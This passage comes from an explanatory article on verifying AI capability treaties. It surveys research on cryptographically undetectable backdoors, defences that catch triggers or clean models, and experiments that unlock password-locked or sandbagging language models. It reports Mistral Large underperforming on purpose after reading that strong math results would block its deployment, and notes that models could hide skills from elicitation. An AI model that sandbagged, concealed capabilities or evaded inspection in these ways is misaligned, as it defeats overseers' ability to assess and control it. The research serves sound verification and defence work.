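The distance in the first bound is total variation distance. Let *p*(*w*) and *q*(*w*) be the probability densities with which the honest and backdoored procedures produce a particular set of weights *w*. Then

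*d* = ½ ∫ |*p*(*w*) − *q*(*w*)| d*w*

This is 0 if the two procedures produce every possible file equally often, and 1 if they have no possible file in common. It also equals the largest gap any test can achieve between how often it flags backdoored networks and how often it flags honestly trained ones.

Take a distance of 0.05, and suppose that an examiner receives one network which is equally likely to be honest or backdoored. The examiner is right if they flag a backdoored network or pass an honest one:

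Pr(right) = ½ Pr(flag, if backdoored) + ½ (1 − Pr(flag, if honest)) = ½ + ½ × gap

The gap can't exceed 0.05, so the best possible examiner is right at most 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

No amount of computing power improves on this, which is why Bogdanov and colleagues call the backdoor statistically undetectable. The bound on distance rests on no unproven assumption, but the bound on strength assumes that lattice problems are hard. If someone found a fast way to solve those problems, this backdoor would stay just as hard to detect, unlike the Fourier-feature one. But outsiders might then be able to find colliding pairs as good as the owner's, in which case the key would no longer give the owner an advantage.

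In another respect the guarantee is weaker than the 2022 one, because the examiner's advantage is not negligible and grows with the number of networks. If a developer trained ten networks independently, either all honest or all backdoored, the distance between the two possibilities could be as large as 0.5, and an examiner could be right up to 75 percent of the time.

The quality of the bounds depends heavily on how much the first layer compresses. With a million inputs and a thousand outputs, the distance is about 0.03 and the strength is roughly 10²⁹⁶ before distortion. With a common choice of activation function, each later layer can reduce the strength by a factor of 100, so thirty layers might reduce it to 10²³⁶, which is still enormous.

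Bogdanov and colleagues also trained a small network on pictures of clothing, but the formulas give no useful guarantee for it. The first layer compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers, which gives a distance of about 0.57 and a strength well below 1. At that distance, an examiner could be right 79 percent of the time. These figures are only a rough guide because they ignore the constants, and the paper leaves exact estimates for particular networks to future work. The experiment does show that the constraints allow some learning. A simple classifier using the network's output labelled about 89 percent of test images correctly, compared with 84 percent for purely linear models. In one example, the network placed an altered picture of an ankle boot much closer to the original than it placed a picture of another ankle boot.

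A separate experiment tested whether outsiders could find collisions in a single random layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs. The planted solution gave a value of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, where zero would be a perfect collision. The best of three search methods reached 0.03, almost 200 million times larger. However, a backdoor that strong lies outside the range in which the statistical guarantee holds, so an examiner with unlimited computing power could detect it. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no examiner with practical computing power could, but leave the question open.

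According to their account of related work, two May 2026 papers report backdoors in more practical image classifiers, with undetectability that is either computational or supported by experiments.

### From colliding inputs to a hidden skill

Language models satisfy the whole-number constraint because text is discrete, but they break the other two. Their first layer is a table that gives each word or word fragment a list of numbers. Training adjusts this table along with the rest of the model, so there is no known distribution from honest training to compare it with.

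The rule about proportional distances fails even for ordinary image classifiers. To sort 784 pixels into ten categories, a network has to discard most of the information, so it maps many different images to the same result. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore tested a network that produces a longer description of each image and left the sorting to a separate classifier. A language model also discards information. It gives much the same answer to two different wordings of a question about the capital of France, so anyone can find colliding prompts, and a key that produces more of them is of very little use.

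Even if a language model met all three constraints, the key would not make it any better at chemistry, as the chemistry example requires. The key makes the model treat one input like another, so a state could use it to find a strange prompt that the model handles just like a normal one.

An attacker would also need a way to put a cryptographic lock into the weights. Developers normally teach a model to respond to a trigger by training it on examples with and without the trigger. Kaneko points out that if this training succeeds, it has learned the rule for recognising triggers, so it can't install a rule that is too hard for any practical method to learn from examples. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the rule was cryptographically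 hard, both stayed at chance.

A developer who wants a lock with cryptographic strength must therefore insert it another way, such as through the random numbers used in training or by editing the weights directly. The obfuscation theorem allows direct editing, but only because it assumes that honest models have been through a similar process. None of these theorems shows that a planted lock would be undetectable in a language model that a developer trained in the usual way and published without further changes.

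An inspector might still not find one. Kaneko's defender needs labelled examples of prompts that do and don't set off the backdoor, and a treaty inspector may have no examples that set it off. The result also concerns reconstructing the rule, which is different from detecting a backdoor or bringing out the skill behind it. Only experiments have addressed whether fine-tuning would recover locked chemistry skills from ordinary weights.

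The theorems do rule out a general guarantee that inspection finds every backdoor. Suppose an inspectorate applies one method to any network, and the method flags 99 percent of backdoored ones. For networks covered by Theorem 7 at a distance of 0.05, the method must also flag at least 94 percent of honest ones, however much computing power the inspectorate has. The inspectorate could refuse to certify any network with a frozen random layer or an obfuscated circuit. Its guarantee would then no longer conflict with the theorems, but it would still need separate evidence that the method works on the networks it accepts.

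## What can be proved in the inspector's favour

The undetectability theorems concern an inspector who receives a file of weights and has to say, before anyone uses it, whether it contains a backdoor. Some other tasks are easier. Researchers have proved that, under certain conditions, a defender can recognise a trigger when someone uses it, or clean a model without finding out whether it had a backdoor.

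### Catching a trigger in use

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) models the first task as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both know a class of functions, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. Each function takes a string of bits and returns 0 or 1. The attacker also knows the defender's strategy.

1. The attacker chooses an honest function *f* from the class, and a distribution *D* that fixes how often each input occurs.
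2. A random draw from *D* picks the trigger *t*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *g* from the same class. It may differ from *f* on at most a share ε of inputs, weighted by how often they occur, and it must differ on *t*.
4. A coin toss decides what the defender receives, which is either *f* with an ordinary input from *D*, or *g* with the trigger. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender sees the complete function, as an inspector with the weights would, and can see its outputs on random inputs. The defender wins by accepting *f* or rejecting *g*. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. In the road-sign example, the defender would be a program in the car that decides whether to trust the classifier's reading of the sign ahead.

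The defender has a chance only because the attacker doesn't choose the trigger. An attacker who could choose it could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere, use an input where they differ as the trigger, and treat either function as the original.

The order of the steps matters too. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all the others. An attacker who saw the trigger before choosing *f* could pick an *f* that answers 1 on the trigger and a *g* that answers 1 on some other input. *g* would answer 0 on the trigger, as an honest function does on nearly every input, so the defender could only guess.

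### How rare the altered inputs must be

With unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend on ε and on the class's VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. Take loan rules of the form "approve if income is above some limit". For one applicant, the bank can get either answer by moving the limit. For two applicants with different incomes, no limit approves the poorer one and rejects the richer one, so the VC dimension is 1. Rules with both a lower and an upper limit have a VC dimension of 2.

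For a class of VC dimension *d*, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best winning probability a defender can guarantee satisfies

1 − 15*d*ε ≤ probability of winning ≤ 1 − ½(*d* − 1)ε

except that neither bound goes below ½, since the defender can always guess. With *d* = 1,000, the bounds are as follows.

| Share of inputs the attacker may alter | Some defender wins at least | No defender can guarantee more than |
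| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.85% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1 million | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |

So defence works when ε is small compared with 1/*d*, and fails when the two are about equal.

The defender wins by training many fresh copies, each on random examples of the suspect function's answers, and rejecting if most of the copies disagree with the suspect function on the input in question. When ε is one in a million, each copy learns from 200,000 examples, so the chance that they include even one altered answer is at most one in five. A copy trained on no altered answers has in effect learned from *f*. It will usually predict *f*'s answer on the trigger too, because the trigger comes from the same distribution as the examples.

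The upper bound comes from an attacker who uses *d* inputs on which the class allows every combination of answers. Changing the answer on one of them produces another, equally plausible function. But no altered input may account for more than a share ε of the distribution, so when ε is tiny the attacker can make only a small part of the distribution ambiguous in this way.

The VC dimension of a neural network is roughly its number of weights, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a summary by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the paper originated. For a model with seven billion weights, the theorem's 98.5 percent guarantee holds only if the attacker alters no more than about one input in seven trillion. A secret phrase easily meets that condition, since four words picked at random from a list of 10,000 already allow 10¹⁶ combinations. The defence is much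 less practical, because each copy would need more than a trillion examples, which amounts to training a new model, and the general learning method in the proof takes exponential time. ARC notes, however, that learning often works better in practice than such bounds suggest.

### Defenders with limited computing power

A class is efficiently learnable if a practical algorithm can learn any function in it from random examples, to any desired accuracy. Christiano and colleagues prove that every such class is also efficiently defendable, as long as ε is small enough. The proof uses the same vote among copies, with the practical algorithm in place of the slow one.

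The converse is false, because some collections of functions can be defended but not learned efficiently. Christiano and colleagues' first counterexample is a collection of random functions, which nobody can learn efficiently. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a second function close enough to the first, and the defender wins by accepting everything. They acknowledge that this is a rather trivial way to win, and offer decision trees as a more natural case.

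A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about single bits of the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If a tree has 1,024 leaves and all inputs are equally likely, a leaf 16 questions deep receives one input in 65,536, so all the leaves at that depth or deeper together receive at most one in 64. A random input therefore rarely gets that deep in an honest tree of this size.

Suppose the attacker may change the tree's answer on fewer than one input in 2³², about four billion. Every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees gets a changed answer. Such inputs must therefore be rare, so the depths of the two leaves must add up to more than 32 questions. The honest tree's leaf is probably less than 16 questions deep, so the backdoored tree's leaf must be more than 16 deep. The defender can reject any input that reaches a leaf 16 or more questions deep, and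 will win at least 63 times in 64.

This defence runs the tree once and needs no examples, whereas Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient way to learn such trees from random examples. They call it mechanistic because it depends on how the function computes its answer. The idea doesn't extend easily to other functions. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor triggered by a single input. On that input, every part of the formula still receives unremarkable values, so checking each part for unusual activity would miss the backdoor. Rewriting the formula first might expose it.

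For general programs, the result favours the attacker. Christiano and colleagues consider Boolean circuits whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. ARC describes these as essentially as expressive as neural networks. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no practical defender can detect the trigger noticeably better than by guessing, even when the attacker changes the answer on only one input and the defender is given that input. The honest function's answers look random to anyone without its secret key, so the changed answer looks no stranger than the correct one, and obfuscation hides the change in the code. A defender with the key could detect the trigger easily.

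### When a state chooses the trigger

The theorem requires a trigger drawn at random from the same distribution as the defender's examples, but a state that hides a chemistry skill chooses its own trigger. Picking the phrase by rolling dice would not meet this requirement, because the phrase would still come from a different distribution. The copies reliably predict the honest answer only on the kind of input they learned from. If a chemistry question opens with four unrelated words, they might disagree with an honest model, and the theorem puts no limit on such false alarms.

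The same difficulty arises in deceptive alignment, the problem that led Christiano and colleagues to the game. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an AI system behaves cooperatively during training and uncooperatively later. Nobody draws the trigger at random in that case either, and Christiano and colleagues say the voting defence may work only by exploiting this flaw in the analogy between the game and deceptive alignment.

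Timing is a more basic problem for a treaty. The defender in the game acts when an input arrives, which suits a bank or a carmaker that runs the model and can put a monitor in front of it. A treaty inspector must reach a verdict before anyone types the trigger phrase. The state will then type it on its own computers, where no monitor is running. Christiano and colleagues chose to study detection in use because the 2022 backdoors had shown that inspection in advance can be impossible, so their positive results do not solve the inspector's problem.

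Their remark about the secret key suggests that an inspector could do better with information about how the developer built the model. One option is a cryptographic proof of training, like the one the bank could demand, but Alam and Saalmann point out that such proofs don't stop a developer from training on false or malicious data. A state could therefore follow the agreed procedure exactly and still train the model on data that teaches it to fail chemistry questions unless the phrase appears.

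### Triggers that a model learned from examples

If the state installed its trigger through training data, Kaneko's theorem about reconstructing trigger rules helps the inspector. The inspector needs no more labelled examples than the attacker used, because the inspector can run the attacker's own training procedure on those examples. The theorem about general circuits doesn't apply here, since it requires an attacker who can write any function directly into the model.

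Kaneko measured how closely the defender matches the attacker, using triggers made of one to ten pieces of text that all had to be present. The defender needed either the same number of examples as the attacker or roughly three times as many. On three kinds of backdoor from earlier research, the attacker's model recognised triggers with 79 to 90 percent accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction did so with 80 to 88 percent.

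Kaneko also tested a defender who had only the backdoored model and no labelled examples. A search program generated likely triggers, and the model's reactions to them served as the labels. This worked as well as correct labels for triggers with one or two parts, but took about three times as many examples for triggers with three to eight parts. With ten parts, most runs failed to reach 95 percent accuracy within 10,000 examples.

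That is encouraging for an inspector, but the search was easier because each backdoor produced one fixed sentence, and the program looked for inputs that made this sentence likely. A chemistry skill has no single telltale output, so an inspector would have to decide what to look for before running the same search.

### Cleaning without looking

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, drop the requirement of a random trigger and let the attacker pick the exact input to corrupt. The attacker can't control the true relationship that the model is supposed to have learned, and the defence relies on that relationship having a simple structure. They compare the defence to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any.

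The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gets 15 percent of sums wrong, scattered at random. To add 58 and 67, you can pick a random number such as 23, ask the program for 58 + 23 and 67 − 23, and then ask it to add the two results. Each attempt uses the program three times, so it fails at most 45 percent of the time. If you repeat this with fresh random numbers and take the most common result, you almost always get 125, without having to find out which sums the program gets wrong.

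Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do something similar for models that predict a number from *n* measurements. Suppose the true price of a house is a linear function of its size, its age and so on. To check the price of one suspicious house, the method picks two random houses that lie on a straight line with it and uses the model's prices for them to extrapolate the price of the suspicious one. Each of the two houses is random on its own, so an attacker who corrupted the model on only a few inputs has probably not affected either price. The method repeats this several times and takes the median estimate.

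This method needs no clean data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with *n*. (An older method, randomised smoothing, queries the model on many slightly altered versions of the same house, so an attacker can defeat it by corrupting the answers for everything near that house.) However, this method loses precision. For the cleaned answer to be within δ of the ideal one, the model must be within δ/(20*n*) on most inputs. With 100 measurements, a guarantee to the nearest $1,000 requires a model that is normally accurate to 50 cents. If the noise in the real data is harmless, a refined version that uses some clean data loses far less precision and also stops the attacker from pushing the answer up or down on average.

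For polynomials of degree *d*, the method fits a curve through *d* + 1 points, but the error can grow by a factor of about (*nd*²)*ᵈ*, where *n* is the number of measurements. With 100 measurements and degree 3, that factor is several hundred million.

Their third class consists of functions on strings of bits that are close to a sum of "parity" terms, each with a weight of at least τ. A parity term depends only on whether an even or odd number of certain bits are on. The class includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits. A known algorithm can list the terms that matter by querying the suspect model, and every sufficiently accurate model yields the same list, even one an attacker chose. The method then estimates the weights from clean data and produces an entirely new model. With τ = 1/4, the method requires the suspect model to be wrong on no more than about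 one input in 2,300.

These methods guarantee essentially the same result whichever accurate model the attacker supplies, though the cleaned model may still be wrong on some inputs. For the parity class, the cleaned model's distribution differs only negligibly from one that depends on the ground truth alone. For linear and polynomial functions, each answer is within δ of a fixed ideal answer, but in the basic versions the attacker may still control where in that range it falls.

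The defender can test the model's accuracy with little work on clean examples, but has to assume that the true function belongs to a class the proofs cover. The proofs also assume that inputs are spread evenly over their range. Some such restriction is necessary because, if the true function has no structure, like a long table of coin tosses, its answers on some inputs reveal nothing about the others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that cleaning the model then takes no less work than learning from scratch.

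### Neutralising what nobody can detect

In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) study inputs that an attacker designs to fool a model. For classifiers, they prove that a defender can detect such inputs if and only if the defender can neutralise them. For tasks with many correct outputs, such as generating text with a language model, they construct an example in which neutralising is possible but detection is provably impossible, given several cryptographic assumptions.

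The expanded 2026 version, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, written with Anastasiia Struss, explains why it is useful for a classifier to have a single right answer. If two classifiers disagree about a road sign, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreement is a warning. Differences between two essays on the same question don't give that warning, because both essays may be good. The paper also proves that, for one specially constructed task, an attacker can break every fixed published model below a certain size, while a defender who does extra work after seeing the input can still answer correctly. If training took a trillion examples, the defender would need roughly a million more.

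For a treaty, the main lesson is that failing to detect a hidden capability does not prove that it cannot be neutralised. But Gluch and colleagues assume that the party who trains the model also defends it and wants it to be sound. They explicitly distinguish this from the case in which someone else supplies a model with a planted backdoor. Their assumption does not hold for a state that publishes a locked model, because that state is both the supplier and the attacker.

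### Whether cleaning would remove a locked skill

Oblivious defence repairs a model that is usually right and occasionally wrong, but the locked chemistry model is usually wrong unless it is given the trigger phrase. If the "truth" means correct chemistry, the model fails the accuracy check because it scores 25 percent without the phrase.

The inspector could instead define the truth as the behaviour of an honest model that never learned chemistry. The locked model would then pass the check, and a cleaned version would give ignorant answers even to prompts containing the phrase, as a capability ban requires. But the inspector would have to know how such a model should answer, and those answers would have to follow a pattern the method can use, as prices follow a straight line. Alam and Saalmann say it is an open question whether natural language has any useful structure of this kind.

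Even then, only a method that produces a new model, as the one for parity terms does, could give the inspector a file without the skill. The methods for linear and polynomial functions correct one answer at a time and leave the model unchanged, so anyone with the weights could skip the correction and type the phrase.

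## Experiments on drawing out a locked capability

Researchers have locked skills in ordinary language models behind a password, then tested whether further training could recover those skills without it.

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), Tice, Kreer and colleagues credit Teun van der Weij and co-authors with the first formal account of sandbagging on AI tests. That year, van der Weij's team showed that a developer can prompt or fine-tune a language model to do badly on chosen capability tests while keeping its general performance, so an inspector who checked only general ability would not notice the change.

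### Unlocking with a few good examples

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models to find out when fine-tuning recovers a hidden skill. Their strong models had 7 billion parameters. Without the password, a locked model imitated a much weaker one, usually with 1 billion parameters.

They locked four skills:

- solving 3,837 programming problems
- solving 12,500 mathematics problems
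- explaining the mistakes in 3,726 pieces of faulty code
- answering 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers many school and university subjects

Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned each locked model on correct answers, without using the password. For the three skills that require long written answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, the multiple-choice test, took a few hundred. They suggest that this is because a multiple-choice answer contains much less information than a written solution and is easier to memorise.

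Fine-tuning brought three of the skills close to the level that the password unlocked, but a gap remained in explaining faulty code, however many reference explanations the researchers used. They had already used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to make the hidden skill better than those explanations. Training on explanations written by the model at full strength closed the gap, but an inspector would not have any.

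A developer might try locking each subject with its own password, so that unlocking one leaves the others locked. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this and found that fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the others about as well as demonstrations drawn from all of them, although the results on MMLU varied by subject. Training on programming also helped to unlock mathematics, and vice versa. "Answer correctly" may be a more natural distinction for a model than "answer correctly in biology". Separate locks also worked less well, since these models did better without their passwords, and worse with them, than models with a single password.

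All of these locks were added after the model had learned the skill. Other research had found that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to undo, so a lock present from the start of training might be harder to open. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with tiny models of 18 million parameters, which learned to apply chains of simple functions to short rows of digits. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as those locked later, but the total was still small. It is uncertain whether the same ratio holds for a large language model, because the researchers could not afford to train one from scratch.

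### When the inspector can only mark the answers

Greenblatt and colleagues tried reinforcement learning because someone who can't write a good solution may still recognise one. They scored each answer 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong. In one version, they had the locked model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the 64 best answers, and repeated this 50 times.

Reinforcement learning recovered most of the programming skill and most of the skill at explaining faulty code. It did much worse on mathematics. The locked model was imitating a 1-billion-parameter model so weak at mathematics that it rarely produced a correct solution, so the training had almost nothing to reward. When the researchers locked a model to produce random text, reinforcement learning made no progress.

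If a locked model answers correctly once in every million attempts, the 32,000 answers produced in the 50 rounds described above have only about a 3 percent chance of including a correct one. In a post about the paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Roger and Greenblatt explain that a model could deliberately hide a skill from this method by giving almost no probability to the answers that would reveal it.

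A few mediocre demonstrations can help reinforcement learning draw out a locked capability. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on a small number of answers from a 7-billion-parameter model before starting reinforcement learning, the models often reached a high score in fewer reinforcement learning steps. The researchers had to stop the fine-tuning earlier than test scores alone would have suggested.

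### Adding noise to the weights

Tice and colleagues' method needs no demonstrations. They add small random numbers to a model's weights, test it again, and repeat with larger numbers. An ordinary model should get steadily worse, but a sandbagging model might improve for a while if the noise damages whatever suppresses the skill before it damages the skill itself.

They measured the effect with an improvement ratio:

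φ = best score with noise ÷ score without noise

For each result, the researchers tried five sets of random numbers and took the highest ratio of the model's score with noise to its score without. Averaged over repeated tests, this ratio was at most about 1.14 for honest models and ranged from about 1.18 to 10.3 for sandbagging models. Most of the sandbagging models had been prompted to underperform, but two were password-locked, and noise multiplied their scores by about three in one case and five in the other. A simple classifier that saw only the ratio was right 96 percent of the time on models it had not trained on.

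The largest ratios are less impressive than they look. A model whose score rises more than tenfold must have started below 10 percent, and random guessing on a test with four options gives 25 percent. Noise that only made the model guess at random would therefore raise its score by a factor of at least 2.5. That rise would still be good evidence of sandbagging, because a model has to know something about the right answers to avoid them so consistently, but it would be a poor measure of how much of the skill the noise had recovered. The chemistry model already scores 25 percent without its password, so noise would have to recover some of its chemistry skill to raise its score.

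Tice and colleagues' most convincing recovery involved Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters. The model found a note in some files saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics, but nobody told it to underperform. It solved 66.6 percent of 30 problems. Two copies with added noise solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the incentive.

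The method depends on chance because the noise is random. Tice and colleagues expect it to work less well on harder tasks, such as software engineering, because noise may damage those skills as easily as it disables the lock.

### Editing a model while it runs

An inspector with the weights can also change the model's internal activity directly. Each layer of a language model adds to a running list of numbers. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) looked for the part of this list that carries the instruction to underperform. They averaged a model's activity over 40 questions in its honest and sandbagging states, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. Then, while the model was sandbagging, they reset its activity along that direction to the honest value at a single layer.

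They scored each edit by how much of the gap it closed:

R = (score after edit − locked score) ÷ (honest score − locked score)

If a model scores 25 percent when locked and 90 percent when unlocked, an edit that raises the locked score to 87.4 percent has a recovery of 0.96, meaning it closes 96 percent of the gap.

The tests used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In some tests the models sandbagged because of a prompt, in others because of fine-tuning with a password, and in others because reinforcement learning had taught them to fail whenever a prompt looked like an evaluation. A run counted as a success if recovery was at least 70 percent. The edit succeeded in 28 of 33 runs, and the median recovery was 96 percent.

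Success depends on editing the right layer. According to Tan and colleagues, early layers record that the model should underperform, and a later layer uses that record to choose an answer. An edit made too early gets overwritten, and one made too late comes after the wrong answer has been chosen. In some of the failed runs, the two processes overlapped. Editing several layers at once worked in one such run, but in another, editing every available layer closed only 16 percent of the gap.

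The same edit failed completely on 15 "circuit-broken" models. Circuit breaking retrains a model to push its internal activity away from its usual values, in this case across many layers whenever the password was missing. Felix Hofstätter and co-authors had used it to make sandbagging models in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), which compares methods for drawing out hidden skills. Tan and colleagues report that the paper had already found that ordinary steering, which also pushes a model's activity in a chosen direction, largely fails on circuit-broken models.

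Tan and colleagues did unlock their circuit-broken models another way. They stored the internal activity that the password produces and replayed it while the model answered questions without the password. This recovered the full skill every time, because they proved that the replay is mathematically equivalent to typing the password. Recording that activity requires the password, so an inspector who could use this method would not need it. A more useful finding is that the stored activity from a wrong password in the same format worked just as well, and part of the right password recovered part of the skill. These locks were much looser than the cryptographic ones in the theorems, where a nearly correct password recovers nothing.

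The single-layer edit has a similar limitation, because the inspector must first run the model in its honest state to find the honest value. If a prompt causes the sandbagging, the inspector can simply leave it out, but a password-locked model requires the password. Tan and colleagues leave open whether the edit could be built from a list of correct answers alone.

### Comparing the methods on locked models

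*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for drawing out a locked capability without the password. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another, and a large model has thousands of them. The researchers measured which heads tend to be active together and sorted them into groups. When a model sandbagged, the links within these groups became sparser. This happened in all four models they examined, with each of the four grouping methods they tried.

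Switching off the heads that had lost the most links brought back some of the hidden performance, and it never lowered an honest model's score by more than 1.25 percentage points. Niyigaba and colleagues then used correct demonstrations to train small adjustments to those heads alone. They tested this on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could contribute to biological, chemical or cyber attacks. A 70-billion-parameter model scored 14.5 percent when prompted to sandbag. Its score rose to 63 percent with the adjusted heads, compared with 58 percent with fine-tuning and 25 percent with noise. Fine-tuning was also far less consistent from one run to the next.

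Results were less consistent for locks trained into the weights. The researchers used two password-locked and two circuit-broken versions of Mistral, following Hofstätter's designs. In each pair, one model came from a "base" version, trained only to predict text, and the other from an "instruct" version, also trained to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

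| Method (Niyigaba and colleagues) | Password-locked base | Password-locked instruct | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Noise in the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
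| Training adjustments to selected heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

On the password-locked models, two simple prompting tricks roughly matched or beat the new method, and did much better than fine-tuning. Surprisingly, this reverses the 2024 results. One likely reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues used multiple-choice benchmarks, the type of question for which Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds of demonstrations. The two studies also used different models and locks, so comparing them doesn't isolate a cause.

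Adding noise worked poorly on all four models, despite its success in Tice and colleagues' tests. The best method for one lock could be among the worst for another, so an inspector would have to try all of them and keep the highest score.

### Revealing a skill or teaching it

The main weakness of fine-tuning as a test is that the longer inspectors fine-tune the chemistry model, the more easily the state can reply that the inspectors taught it the chemistry.

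Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way around the problem for factual knowledge. They studied unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge it has learned. Their test uses facts that nobody could work out from one another. For example, knowing the dates of a hundred other events doesn't tell you whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If a model seems to have forgotten a set of such facts, and retraining it on some of them brings back the others, the others must still have been in the weights.

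They retrained each model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 different ones. The measure was:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

A rate near 100 percent means that the unlearning removed almost nothing. For knowledge from the original training, the rate was at least 88 percent with every unlearning method the researchers tested. The facts included historical dates and material from a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions.

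To check that the retraining was not simply teaching the answers, Deeb and Roger made up a list of names and birthdays. A model that had never seen the list got only 31 percent of the test birthdays right after retraining on the others, not much above the 25 percent expected from guessing. When they taught a model the whole list by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, two of the three unlearning methods kept recovery rates below 35 percent. They suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is shallow and easier to remove. If so, experiments that teach a model artificial facts and then delete them make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

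This test is very useful to an inspector because the state can't explain a high recovery rate by saying that the inspector taught the model the answers. A low rate is harder to interpret, because if a developer hid each fact in a different part of the model, restoring some of them might not restore the rest. Deeb and Roger tried one demanding case, in which a model concealed some people's birthdays but not others'. Its score on the concealed birthdays fell to 35 percent, and retraining raised it to 83 percent. They caution that this result may not carry over to more natural cases.

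The test also covers only facts. Learning to write one program makes you better at writing others, so programming can't be divided into independent pieces, and Deeb and Roger say their method does not apply to it. Chemistry includes both facts and skills, so an inspector could use the test on the boiling points of a few hundred compounds, but not on the ability to plan a reaction.

### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

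For skills like these, an inspector can measure how fast the model learns. A model that already has the skill should reach a given score in fewer training steps than one that has to acquire it. But Deeb and Roger point out that the number of steps can't be interpreted by itself, because nobody knows how many a model without the skill would need. The inspector therefore also has to train a comparable model that lacks the skill, in exactly the same way, as a control.

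*Lost but not erased* (2026) describes this kind of comparison in speech models. Some models were trained first on German and then on another language, and lost their German. The controls started with English instead. When both groups were later trained on German, the models that had started with German reached 70 percent accuracy sooner. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers, which suggests that the traces of German were mostly in the parts that process basic sounds.

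A study of small language models helps explain why lost skills come back so easily. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on an artificial grammar with several ways to write each symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of those ways. The models soon stopped producing the missing forms but still understood them in prompts, and this understanding faded only after orders of magnitude more training. A model that had learned two languages and then trained on just one showed the same pattern.

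The two changes also respond differently to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. Halving it makes the behaviour take about twice as long to disappear, and the underlying knowledge about four times as long. An honest developer who is trying to remove a forbidden skill and stops training once the test score has fallen has probably stopped much too early. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar difficulty with existing unlearning methods, which tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model broadly.

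Models that never learned the hidden material resist fine-tuning for much longer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents, and the researchers detected no loss of unrelated ability. The filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues note that protections added after training consistently fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

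This gap is wide enough to be useful. If a few hundred training steps restored the chemistry model's exam score, the model would look much more like one with suppressed knowledge than one that had never read any chemistry. That result would not prove deliberate concealment, because an honest but failed attempt at unlearning would often produce it too. An honest state would have a much better chance of passing if it filtered the training data instead.

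Finding a suitable control is the hard part. A strong general model probably learns chemistry faster than a weak one, even if neither was trained on it, so the control should match the suspect in size, training and general ability. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released are small, and the filtering removed knowledge about biological threats, not chemistry. Most other published models were trained on plenty of chemistry. To make a close match, the inspectors would have to train a model like the state's from scratch on filtered data, at enormous cost and without the original training set. With a poor match, learning ten times faster than the control would still look suspicious, but learning twice as fast might only mean that the suspect is a better model.

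*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearned knowledge came back more readily when the new training text resembled the deleted text in sentence structure than when it dealt with the same topic. This held for all three unlearning methods in the study. An inspector who retrained a model only on loosely written chemistry articles could therefore miss knowledge that text phrased like the exam questions would have brought out. The finding also means that a high score after retraining may not come from new chemistry in the training material.

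### When nobody can demonstrate the skill

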